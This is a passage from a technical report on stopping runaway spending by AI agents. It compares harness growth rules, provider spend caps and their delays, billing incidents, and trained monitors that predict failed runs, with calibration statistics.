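In the cost example, the prompt grows by exactly 2,000 tokens per step, so none of the growth rules would halt the run. The moderate rule would immediately halt an agent that read a 12,000-token file, but coding agents often need to read files that large. The rule would also miss the agent that kept searching for "timeout", because each "no matches" result adds only a few tokens. A repeat counter and a growth rule therefore catch mostly different failures.

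Zhang and colleagues replayed recordings of 41 attacks in which a tool kept inflating the prompt over several steps. Every preset stopped all 41. In a revised version of the moderate preset, the growth rule acted first in 40 of them. They also compared a slightly adjusted growth rule with a fixed limit of 20,000 tokens per prompt, using one recording of each of six attack types. The growth rule acted after 2.3 steps on average, when the attacks had reached about 5% of their cost. The fixed limit acted after 4.7 steps, at 26%.

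Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the perfect result probably overstates how well the rule would work against an attacker who knew about it. Zhang and colleagues did build a few sequences that grew slowly enough to avoid the rule, and the other limits stopped those. They have not released their code or data, so the results are hard to check.

### False trips on longer tasks

The moderate growth rule stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, or 0.19%. Both had short first prompts, so even an ordinary tool result was several times larger. With a first prompt of 300 tokens, for example, a result of 2,100 tokens exceeds both three times the prompt's length and the rule's 2,000-token minimum. Treating every first prompt as at least 768 tokens long removed both false stops, though Zhang and colleagues chose that adjustment after seeing the results.

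The 0.19% figure is a poor guide to long tasks, because these runs averaged only about three steps. The rule had 2,292 chances to trip and stopped two runs. If every later step carried the same risk, a run of 100 steps would have about an 8% chance of a false trip. That estimate is rough, since the risk may depend mostly on the length of the first prompt.

The other limits performed much worse on longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and the moderate limit of five consecutive tool steps interrupted every one at step six. They then applied this limit only when the prompt was also growing quickly. The new version interrupted none of the 60 and, together with the other limits, still stopped all 41 attacks. The unchanged 10-cent cap still stopped seven of the workflows early.

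Their limits on prompt size would also be too low for most coding agents. In the cost example, the prompt passes 20,000 tokens at step seven, so the moderate preset would stop a healthy run by that step. Even the relaxed preset would stop it by step 47. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to derive their own values instead of copying the experimental ones.

### Caps that rise with progress

A fixed cap is the same for a run that has almost finished and one that has achieved nothing. Zhang and colleagues tried a cap that starts at 10 cents and rises to 13 cents once the agent has reached 7 of 10 milestones, and to 16 cents after all 10. The harness checked each milestone itself, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the cap by claiming progress.

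They tested the rising cap on 24 tasks with Mistral Small 4, running each task once with that cap and once with a fixed cap of 10 cents. The agent completed 22 tasks with the rising cap and 13 with the fixed one. The fixed cap interrupted nine tasks before they finished, and the rising cap interrupted none. The average cost per task was 11.3 cents with the rising cap and 9.9 cents with the fixed one.

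This result is weak evidence for a rising cap, because the fixed cap was too low for the work. The median run with the rising cap cost 11.4 cents, so a fixed cap of 10 cents was bound to stop some runs that would have succeeded. A fixed cap of 16 cents might have let just as many tasks finish, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one. The rising cap's advantage is that it stops a run without progress at 10 cents instead of 16, and testing that would require runaway runs among the tasks.

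The order of the runs also mattered. Under the fixed cap, the agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when that run came first, and 9 of 12 when it came second and could read text the other run had already cached. The same work can therefore fit under a dollar cap or exceed it, depending on what is already cached.

Milestones also have to be defined before the run starts, and ordinary code has to be able to check them. This is realistic for a task with a fixed list of facts to find or records to process, but harder for a task like "find out why the server is slow", where an agent might make no visible progress until the end.

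### Forcepoint's simulation

Forcepoint, a data security company, simulated a research agent reading a source designed to keep suggesting new topics. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls and spent $10, according to SC Media. With a call budget, a limit on how deeply it could follow topics and a circuit breaker that stopped the run when tasks multiplied, it made one call and spent 2 cents.

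Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh told SC Media that the company had set the 500-call ceiling and the price of 2 cents per call for the demonstration. The $10 bill was for 500 calls at that price, and the 2-cent bill was for one call. A ceiling of 5,000 calls would have cost $100. The tool lookup was also simulated, and Forcepoint had not seen a real case of this attack.

The simulation shows that an agent without limits can follow an endless list and that a limit stops it, but it doesn't measure how often this happens or what it would cost. It also doesn't establish whether the protected agent could do its job, since an agent that stops after one tool call has done very little research. A more useful test would give the same limits to an agent with a genuine source that has 30 related articles, and count how many the agent reads.

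This kind of overspending doesn't require an attacker. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* reports Forcepoint's warning that a badly configured automation or a long session can also cause it, as happened in most of the documented cases.

### OWASP's ranking

Forcepoint took its scenario from the 2026 edition of a list of risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). The list uses the term "unbounded consumption" for applications without proper controls on how much they consume. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists this risk sixth, behind prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain problems and the poisoning of data and models. It was tenth in the 2025 edition, according to SC Media.

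The rise from tenth to sixth suggests that security specialists now take runaway costs more seriously. OWASP describes the guide as grounded in thousands of real incidents, but the ranking doesn't measure frequency, so the rise doesn't show that overruns have increased by any particular amount. The category also covers more than runaway agents, including people who run up bills with stolen keys and competitors who send huge numbers of queries to copy a model.

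SC Media quotes an example from the list in which a conversation's cost per turn rises from about a tenth of a cent to about 50 cents by turn 100. If the rise is steady, the whole conversation costs about $25. No single request looks unusual, so a per-request limit never triggers, and a dozen or more such conversations cost hundreds of dollars. A budget for each run would stop each conversation at the same amount.

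### What agent products offer for each run

Limits on steps are much more common than limits on dollars. Pydantic AI has a limit on tokens, though Khan's catalogue includes a complaint that an example in Pydantic AI's documentation exceeded the default. Khan also mentions dollar limits in two agent projects. One is a monthly budget and the other is a proposed maximum cost per message, so neither covers exactly one run.

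LiteLLM can attach a dollar budget to each key it issues, so limiting each run would require a new key every time the agent started. In Khan's tests, this budget counted the cost of each call afterward, and spending exceeded a 2-cent cap in all 30 runs. Agent Contracts, a research framework that refuses calls in advance, stayed under the same cap, as did Khan's library and a Python counter with a lock.

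Microsoft describes a newer design called TokenOps, which keeps a separate ledger for every run. Each agent normally checks a local copy of the run's total and corrects the shared ledger just after the call. The check is fast because it only compares two numbers. But several sub-agents may briefly hold outdated totals, so the five sub-agents with one dollar left could probably still overspend unless the operator used a stricter setting.

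TokenOps tries to change the next call before halting a run, for example by using a cheaper model or a shorter prompt, because, according to Microsoft, halting a legitimate run causes the kind of outage the operator wanted to avoid. This is easier with a dollar budget than with a step limit, because the harness can track spending and act at 80% of the cap.

These products control only the calls that pass through them. To budget for other charges, such as the DN42 agent's rented machines, the harness would have to assume how long each machine would run and reserve its estimated cost before the agent could start it.

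## Spend caps on accounts and cloud bills

A budget inside the harness can fail if the harness has a bug, and it doesn't cover spending on services the harness doesn't meter. The companies that bill for usage can also set limits, which apply to every program on the account, including those with no budget of their own. These limits act more slowly because the provider has to add up usage from many machines before comparing the total with the limit.

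These companies offer several spending controls that are easy to confuse. An alert sends a message when spending passes a set amount but doesn't stop calls. A hard cap blocks further calls. A prepaid balance works like a hard cap at the amount the owner has paid in. An automatic top-up removes that cap by buying more credit whenever the balance runs low.

### What each provider stops

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an owner can set a monthly limit for the whole organisation or for one project, a subdivision of the account with its own keys. Calls over the limit fail with an error only if the owner also switches on "Enforce a hard limit".

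OpenAI's caps have not always blocked calls. Willison (2024) quoted a settings page on which OpenAI promised to reject requests once a project passed its cap. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a user later reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the limits were now notifications only. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, another user describes a project that spent $1,800 against a $1,000 cap, though the participants disagree about how long hard limits had been gone. An owner who set a cap some time ago should check that it still blocks calls, for example by running a test project with a cap of a few dollars.

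Anthropic caps each customer's monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, according to its *Rate limits*. Customers can set lower limits for the organisation or for a workspace, Anthropic's equivalent of a project. Calls over any of these limits fail. A limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts, but the organisation's limit covers those sessions.

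Google has two kinds of spend cap. In AI Studio, its site for developers, an owner can cap a project's monthly spending on Gemini models. Google's *Billing* explains that API keys share their project's limits and have none of their own. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a broader kind. Each of these caps blocks new use of one service in one project, and they currently work with four services, including the Gemini API.

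AWS has long relied on alerts. A budget's owner can attach an action to it, such as a rule that forbids starting new machines, but AWS updates budget information at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. Its anomaly detector only sends alerts, and AWS did not extend it to other companies' models, such as Claude, until August (AWS, 2026). AWS has now begun offering a cap that pauses a whole project when its spending reaches a monthly limit, which must be at least $20. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that the rollout is gradual and covers new customers only.

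| Control | At the limit | Published delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Message only | None given |
| OpenAI hard limit | Calls fail | "Not instantaneous" |
| Anthropic caps and limits | Calls fail | None given |
| Google project cap in AI Studio | Gemini calls stop for that project | About 10 minutes, longer for agent sessions |
| Google Cloud spend cap | New use of one service stops | Not instant, no figure given |
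| AWS budget | Message, with an optional action | Usually 8 to 12 hours between updates |
| AWS project spend limit | Every resource in the project stops | None given |

### Rate of spending times delay

A cap can't act on spending that the provider hasn't yet counted. If an account spends at a rate *r* and usage takes a time *d* to register, the cap lets through roughly

overshoot = *r* × *d*

Calls already under way when the cap takes effect add a little more to the overshoot, because Google Cloud, for example, lets them finish. The spending rate has to include everything the account is running, so ten agents looping at once overshoot the cap by ten times as much as one.

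The table applies the formula to three of the documented cases, assuming that each had continued at its average rate.

| Case | Spending per hour | Overshoot after 10 minutes | Overshoot after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | $8,300 | $600,000 |
| DN42 scan | $270 | $45 | $3,300 |
| Claude Code summarising loop | $2.45 | $0.41 | $29 |

The accounting agent's incident took less than an hour, so an AWS budget would probably not have registered it until it was over. A budget with a ten-minute delay would have saved most of the money. Even a twelve-hour delay would have been tolerable for the Claude Code loop.

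An owner can also use the formula to choose the cap. Someone who can afford to lose $10,000, and whose agents could spend $50,000 an hour, should set a cap with a ten-minute delay at about $1,700. If they can afford to lose only $5,000, no cap is low enough, because the overshoot alone exceeds that amount. They would have to reduce the rate of spending instead.

Providers' rate limits, which restrict calls and tokens per minute, also limit how fast an account can spend. On the lowest of Anthropic's three standard tiers, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 two million new input tokens a minute and receive 400,000 output tokens. At the prices used earlier, that is about $18 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would allow about $180 of spending. But Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards this limit, and cache reads make up most of the cost of a long loop. The limit therefore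 restrains many new agents better than one long-running agent with a large history. Owners can set lower rate limits for a workspace, but this also slows legitimate work.

InfoQ reports that AWS's activity log records the start of a machine or a model call within minutes, while the charge can take a day to appear in billing data. The article describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and received a $14,000 charge for one day, after attackers stole its keys and used them to call Claude. An alert on those calls could have reached the agency while the spending was still small. InfoQ also recommends rules that forbid expensive types of machine. Such a rule would have stopped the DN42 agent from starting its five oversized machines.

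### The Gemini research agent

A cap can fail for much longer than its published delay. In *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports giving a document of about 65,000 tokens to Deep Research Max, a preview version of Google's research agent. The user set a spend cap of 1 euro and later raised it to 8. The attempts ended in errors and showed no tokens used, so the user gave up and disabled the key for future chats.

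Four days later, the user learned by email that Google had paused the service because of the cap. The account was 138 euros overdue, and the billing page listed more than 26 million input tokens. The user said the agent had been looping on Google's servers for over 92 hours. The token count is about 400 times the length of the document, which fits the user's guess that the agent kept rereading it.

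The published ten-minute delay is too short to explain the bill. A bill of 138 euros over 92 hours averages 1.50 euros an hour, so ten minutes of usage would cost 25 cents. Google probably didn't register the usage until much later, perhaps when the session ended. Its billing guide warns that agent sessions may run over a project's cap. A cap that refuses new requests also can't stop a loop that runs inside a request the provider has already accepted. A budget in the user's own code would have had the same problem, because the code would have made one call of unknown cost.

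Google's support staff called API management a "shared responsibility" and reduced the bill, but the user still had to pay about 18 euros, on top of 8 euros of credit already used. Another person in the thread reports being billed for research queries that never finished. The replies include no explanation from Google, so the cause is unknown. The figures come from one customer.

### Balances that refill themselves

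Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. Mint, citing his interview with *Fortune*, reports that his account refilled itself in $1,000 steps without requiring his approval. Many of his staff have spending limits and must ask before exceeding them, but he has no such limit.

Jenkins attributes some of the cost to the agent's own mistakes and to its drifting from the original task, sometimes with his encouragement. Because he directed at least part of the work, this was not a clear case of a runaway agent. It does show how automatic top-ups remove the limit set by a prepaid balance. The agent would otherwise stop when the money ran out, give or take the delay, but with top-ups the balance only determines how often the provider charges the card.

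Topping up in small amounts doesn't solve this, as the Semafor editor's account refilled $5 at a time and still lost nearly $500. A monthly limit on top-ups bounds the loss. An account that starts with $50 and can buy at most $200 a month automatically can spend $250 in the first month, plus any overshoot. OpenAI and Google both offer such a limit, but it's optional. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* notes that auto-reload is on by default when a customer first buys credit. It also advises customers not to treat the balance as an instant cutoff, because usage can continue briefly after the credit runs out. This can leave a negative balance, which the next purchase pays off.

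Automatic top-ups are reasonable for a business that serves customers through a model, because its service could otherwise stop when the balance reaches zero. Google recommends auto-reload for this reason. The argument is weaker for an experimental agent that nobody is watching.

### One cap, many services

When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, every key in every project on the billing account stops working. Suppose a company runs a customer-service bot and an experimental agent on the same account, and the agent starts looping on the second day of the month. If the loop uses up the balance or reaches a monthly account cap, the bot stops too, which is a false trip because only the agent was looping. Under a monthly cap, the bot could stay off for four weeks unless someone raises the limit.

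Giving each agent its own project and cap largely avoids this. An account-wide cap can then be set well above the sum of normal spending, as a last resort. Monthly caps still work poorly for runs that last hours, because a cap large enough for a month of work lets a single runaway agent spend the whole month's budget. Anthropic's gateway software for Claude apps allows shorter periods, and Anthropic gives the example of a $100 daily cap for each contractor.

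A harness can also treat a spend cap as a temporary rate limit, because OpenAI's hard limits and Anthropic's tier caps both return status code 429, which normally means "too many requests, try again shortly". A harness that retries on every 429 could keep trying until the next month. To tell the two apart, it has to read the more detailed error code.

Once an owner lifts a Google Cloud cap by hand, it won't trip again that month unless they also raise the amount. If they lift it to restore the bot without finding the looping agent, both can keep spending without a cap.

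Caps on cloud accounts can do lasting damage. AWS offers optional controls that act several days before a project would reach its limit. One of them shuts down the most expensive resources, which can mean terminating a machine after saving its disks, or deleting a model the customer trained. If the owner takes no action for 90 days after a project hits its limit, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. AWS says these limits are designed for experiments and learning, and are suitable for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable.

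The cost estimates behind a cap can also be wrong. Engadget's *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* describes a pricing fault that led AWS to show some customers estimated bills in the millions or billions of dollars. One customer panicked and destroyed everything on the account. Engadget doesn't report that any automatic cap tripped, but a cap that relied on those estimates could have.

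### Charges outside the cap

A cap at a model provider covers only that provider's charges, so it would not have covered the machines the DN42 agent rented. Even a cloud company's own cap may leave such machines running. Google Cloud's cap stops new calls to the chosen service, but persistent computing and storage continue to incur charges. AWS's project limit stops every resource in the project. AWS also describes the limit as the most the owner will pay, and its instructions for restarting a paused project mention usage it did not charge for. This suggests that AWS does not charge for at least part of the usage over the limit, whereas Google does.

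For accounts without that limit, stopping a machine may not be enough. AWS warns that if a budget action stops a machine in a group that AWS keeps at a set size, AWS starts a replacement. The owner needs a second action that removes the permission to start machines.

AWS is also trying to shorten the delay for model calls. At its re:Invent conference in 2026, it announced Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user, group or application a dollar budget. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying the budget is "enforced before a request ever gets to the model". That resembles the reservations a harness can make, but only if the gateway also sets aside the cost of calls still in progress. If it compares each request with a total that is several minutes old, the overshoot formula still applies. Few customers can check how it works yet, because the gateway is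 still in a restricted preview, according to CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026).

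## Predicting that a run will fail

A run can also make no progress without repeating a call or reaching a limit. Suppose an agent investigating a slow server reads a different log file at every step, at 3 cents a step, and learns nothing useful. No call repeats, and a 10-dollar cap allows over 300 steps. To stop this agent sooner, the harness needs evidence about the work itself. It can check for observable progress, such as more passing tests or new information. It can also use a prediction of whether the run will succeed, usually from a model trained on earlier runs. These can disagree, because an agent can make progress on a task it will never finish, or be close to an answer without observable progress.

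### Observable progress

The simplest progress signal is a number that should improve as the work goes on, such as the count of failing tests. The harness records the best value so far and trips the circuit breaker if too many steps pass without a better one. If it compared each value with the previous one instead, an agent that alternates between five and six failing tests would seem to improve every second time.

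Even a rule that halts an agent after three test runs without a new lowest failure count can stop good work. If an agent reorganises the code halfway through, its test runs might show 12, 9, 9, 14, 11 and 6 failures. The rule would halt it after the fifth run, just before its best result.

To measure new information, the harness can count the lines in each observation that haven't appeared earlier in the run. An agent that repeats a fruitless search scores zero after the first attempt. But an agent reading server logs gets hundreds of new lines at every step, so its count stays high even if none of them are relevant to its task.

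Passing tests can also be misleading. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The agent's own tests passed and it was ready to finish, but its fix failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

Many failing runs also show little sign of trouble until late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models read complete failed runs and rate each step from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, 11.3% of steps received a high rating, and the first came 63% of the way through on average. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the figures were 9.5% and 69%. The models knew how each run had ended, which makes the decisive steps easier to spot than they would be during the run. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern.

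Evidence that a run will fail is worth acting on even when it comes late, because later steps cost more. In the earlier cost example, a 200-step run costs about $10.30 in cached input. Stopping it at step 126, 63% of the way through, would save $5.70, or 55% of the cost.

### Asking the agent

An agent may have information about its chances of success that the harness can't measure. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run one step at a time and asked the same model how much more of the budget it would need. The model could answer with a range, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or with "impossible". Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had halted each run at the first "impossible".

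| Model | Failed runs halted | Tokens saved on failed runs | Checks on successful runs wrongly answered "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The loss was small partly because most of the runs were short. The rates in the last column are per check, and a successful run has to pass every check. If errors were independent, even Claude Opus 4.7's 2.2% rate would halt 89% of successful 100-step runs. Errors probably cluster in the same runs, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 2.2%.

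The models were also too optimistic. For every combination of model and task type, they underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On failed runs, they still rated more than 70% of tasks as feasible after 60% of the budget was gone, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth. The savings are larger than this suggests, probably because a single "impossible" rating ends the run, even if the model would have rated the task feasible at the next step.

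Lin and colleagues ran tests in four environments, two of them very small. They allowed 2,500 tokens for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and 3,500 for questions that need several searches. The other two were a simulated warehouse, which took 12 steps, and real GitHub issues from the SWE-bench benchmark, which took up to 160. Savings were largest on the warehouse and SWE-bench, and nearly zero on the search questions, where most runs ended before the model could detect a failure.

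"Impossible" here means impossible within the budget. Liang and colleagues object that such a rule can stop a run that would eventually have succeeded. Stopping that run is right for an operator whose budget is fixed, but the rule doesn't identify runs that would never succeed.

The savings also leave out the cost of asking. In the earlier example, step 100 costs about 6 cents. An extra question at that point would have to resend the history, which costs about 4 cents even from the cache. Asking at every step would add roughly two thirds to the bill, so on a long run it makes sense to ask only occasionally.

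Training helps, but the gains may not carry over to other kinds of task. Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether Sokoban tasks were feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. When Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different kind of task, the models kept only 17 to 36% of their score.

### A monitor that reads the last few steps

Other methods leave the agent alone and have a separate, smaller model score the run. Liang and colleagues trained theirs, also called StopLoss, on recorded coding runs covering 4,867 tasks. They cut each run into windows and labelled windows from failed runs "abort" and those from successful runs "continue", or "deliver" for the last two steps.

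The monitor checks the agent every three steps, starting at step 5. It reads the step number and the three most recent actions with their observations, and outputs the probability of "abort" as a failure score. The main version averages the scores of five trained copies, and the harness halts the run if the average reaches a threshold. The monitor works without changes to the agent's model or access to its internals.

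The labels are crude, because a run that failed at step 40 may have been going well at step 8, but the scores are still somewhat informative. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The monitor reached 0.642 at step 5 of runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked GitHub issues, while the same models without the training scored 0.494. The monitor still ranks about a third of pairs of failed and successful runs wrongly, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

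### Choosing the threshold

Liang and colleagues choose the threshold from runs that succeeded, as follows:

1. Collect finished successful runs and score each one at the steps where the breaker would check it.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run, because a single score above the threshold halts the run. A run that scored 0.31, 0.62 and 0.44 counts as 0.62.
3. Decide what share of successful runs the breaker may halt, multiply it by the number of runs and round down. With 20 runs and a share of 10%, the result is 2.
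4. Sort the highest scores and set the threshold just above the third. If the list begins 0.91, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, the threshold is just above 0.78.

This threshold would have halted two of the 20 successful runs. The choice of threshold depends only on successful runs, but the breaker's usefulness also depends on how many failed runs it catches. If 8 of 20 failed runs score above 0.78, it catches 40% of them. A better predictor would catch more failed runs while halting the same share of successful ones.

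Sparing 18 of 20 past runs doesn't guarantee that 90% of future successful runs will survive, because 20 runs is a small sample. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, correct for this with a standard statistical bound. For the example, it is the survival rate *p* at which 18 or more of 20 runs would survive only 5% of the time:

190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰ = 0.05

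The solution is about 0.72. With 95% confidence, the operator can therefore promise only that at least 72% of future successful runs will survive.

With only 20 runs, no threshold can support a promise of 90% survival. Even if all 20 survived, the bound would be 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. To promise a survival rate ρ, the operator needs at least ln 0.05 / ln ρ successful runs.

| Promised survival of successful runs | Fewest successful runs needed |
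|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

These are the minimum sample sizes for a breaker that halts none of the runs in the sample. A breaker that catches many failures usually has to halt a few successful runs too, and that requires a larger sample. With 100 successful runs, a promise of 90% allows the breaker to halt four of them. When the sample is too small for the promise, Ruan and colleagues' method halts nothing.

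### What the guarantee assumes about future tasks

The promised rate of false trips holds only if future runs resemble the ones used for calibration, with the same mix of tasks, model and harness. Liang and colleagues calibrated the monitor for GPT-5.6 Luna on 90 successful runs from one collection of coding tasks, with a target of 5% false trips, and applied the threshold unchanged to two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor halted 1.0% of the successful runs. On part of SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks cost more to run, it halted 27.8%.

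The tasks must have differed, because bad luck in the sample can't plausibly explain this. The threshold allowed four of the 90 calibration runs to be halted, and the same statistical bound puts the true rate at no more than about 10%. Liang and colleagues suggest that run length contributed, because successful runs took a median of 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified. A longer run has more checks that could trip falsely. Successful runs on Pro may also have scored higher at each check.

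| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs halted | Failed runs halted | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, 40 of the 70 halts were false. A guarantee about the average rate of false halts also doesn't ensure that they are spread evenly across benchmarks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Liang and colleagues calibrated the breaker on a mixture of successful runs from both benchmarks. It then halted about 2% of successful runs overall, well under the 5% target, but all nine were on Pro. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

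The same thing could happen to long tasks. If they make up 5% of an operator's successful runs, a breaker could halt every one of them and still meet a guarantee of 95% survival. An operator who cares about long runs has to calibrate separately for them. Ruan and colleagues add that after a shift in tasks, the operator has to update both the predictor and its thresholds with newly labelled runs. The same is probably true after a change of model.

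### When a monitor pays for itself

A monitor costs money and sometimes halts good runs, so it has to save enough to cover both. Liang and colleagues express this as a ratio. Let *g* be the share of the agents' running costs that halting avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the same costs, and *r* the share of successful runs that the breaker halts. The cost per solved task is then multiplied by

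(1 − *g* + *m*)/(1 − *r*)

which is below 1 only if *g* > *m* + *r*.

Large general-purpose models often fail this test. Liang and colleagues gave six of them the same windows as the small monitor. With Claude Opus 5 monitoring Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, *g* was 0.160, *m* was 0.449 and *r* was 0.043, so each solved task cost 34.7% more. Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, with an AUC of 0.747, but its checks cost too much. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on the 425 Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna cost $33.20, compared with $28.44 for the runs themselves and $0.44 for the small monitor's checks.

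These figures assume full price for cached text, which probably overstates the monitor's savings. The 4.5% saving on Verified would disappear if monitoring cost 3.8 times as much relative to the runs, and cache discounts could cut the cost of the runs by that factor. The larger savings on Pro held up even when Liang and colleagues multiplied the monitoring cost by ten.

A monitor can lower the cost per solved task and still not be worth using. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the published figures imply that the monitor saved roughly 11 dollars over 213 runs but reduced the number of solved tasks by 40, a saving of about 27 cents per lost solution. Few people who want a bug fixed would accept that trade, but it makes more sense for someone running huge numbers of interchangeable tasks on a fixed budget.

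### Reading the model's activations

Ruan and colleagues predict whether a run will fail from the activations of the agent's own model, without asking the model anything. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes for each token it processes. For each of the first six steps, the researchers trained a separate probe on the activations at the last token of the agent's action. Each probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it to a probability that the run will fail.

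Each check needs its own threshold, and the false trips add up. If two checks each allow 98% of successful runs to finish, together they allow 98% if they halt the same successful runs and only 96% if they halt different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of strictness settings across the six steps on a separate set of runs. They kept the combination that saved the most tokens while allowing the chosen share of successful runs, plus a margin of two percentage points, to finish.

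They tested this with three small models on TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the best result on each benchmark and the weakest of the six results.

| Test | Tokens saved, 90% survival target | 95% target | 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
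| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 12.0% |

Sparing more successful runs cuts the savings roughly in half from the first column to the last. A 90% target means losing a tenth of the solved tasks, which is a large loss for most users of agents.

The savings also depend on when the check is strict. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, a single check at the best step saved 8.3% instead of 54.9%, because the probe was weak at step one and strong from step three.

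Activations gave much earlier warning than behaviour. A predictor that used only behaviour, such as output length and the number of error messages, was barely better than chance at the first step. At the 95% target, it saved 9.9% of tokens on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 41.6% for the activation probe. Adding the behavioural signals to the probe didn't help. Baidya and colleagues found that evidence comes late, which seems to conflict with this result, but they rated visible text. A model's activations may reflect that it has misunderstood the task before it does anything visibly wrong. They may also reflect the task's difficulty, in which case the probe would tend to halt hard tasks that the agent could have solved.

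The two-point margin doesn't guarantee that survival will meet the target. Across 20 random splits of the TextCraft runs, survival fell below the target in up to four splits with the margin and up to 12 without it. For a formal guarantee, the operator has to fix the thresholds and then test them once on new successful runs.

An operator can use this method only by running the model or through a provider that exposes activations, so it doesn't work with a closed model behind an ordinary API. Ruan and colleagues measured savings in generated tokens, but most of a long run's cost comes from resending the history, so the savings in dollars could be quite different.

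### Learning from earlier runs

Baidya and colleagues built a monitor for runs in which signs of failure are few and appear late. One small network estimates the chance of failure from an embedding of the run so far. A second learns from complete runs which steps tend to matter, and keeps the strongest warning signs seen so far. A third combines their outputs. Training the monitor requires only recorded runs and their outcomes, not labels for individual steps.

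With the same rule for stopping, this raised the best accuracy from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld and from 92.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld. The gain on AppWorld is too small to be sure of, since the uncertainty ranges overlap. The practical advantage is that each decision cost only about 0.001 to 0.003 cents on these two benchmarks, compared with 3 cents for asking GPT-5.2. Operators can also adjust a single setting to trade earlier alerts for more accurate ones without retraining. Baidya and colleagues caution that better alerts don't by themselves mean more successful tasks or lower total costs.

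Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, compare an unfinished run with earlier runs of the same task. Their model, Precog-RM, converts the actions and observations of a run into a point in an abstract space. It averages the points of a few successful runs and, separately, of a few failed ones. A new run's chance of failure depends on its distances from the two averages, *d*ₛ for success and *d*₍f₎ for failure:

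P(failure) = exp(−*d*₍f₎) / (exp(−*d*₍f₎) + exp(−*d*ₛ))

If a run is at distance 1 from the failures and 3 from the successes, its chance of failure is 88%. A breaker set to trip at 80% would halt it, and one set at 90% would let it continue.

For complete runs, Precog-RM separated successes from failures well, with an AUC of up to 0.95. Unfinished runs were harder to predict. Gill and colleagues let the model end a run early if it was at least 90% confident that the run would succeed or fail. On Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, it ended 45% of runs, correctly predicted the outcome of 84% of those and saved 20% of all steps. On BFCLv3, a test of function calls, it ended 37%, correctly predicted 90% of those and saved 16% of steps. With a threshold of 80%, the share of steps saved roughly doubled, but accuracy fell to 74% and 77% respectively. On AgentClinic, a simulated medical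 setting, its predictions were near chance, though it also ended far fewer runs there.

These results depend on having labelled runs of the same task. An operator who reconciles the same kind of ledger every night might have them, but someone who asks an agent to repair a single fault doesn't. Gill and colleagues also left out tasks that the agent always solved or always failed, so the results describe only tasks with mixed outcomes.

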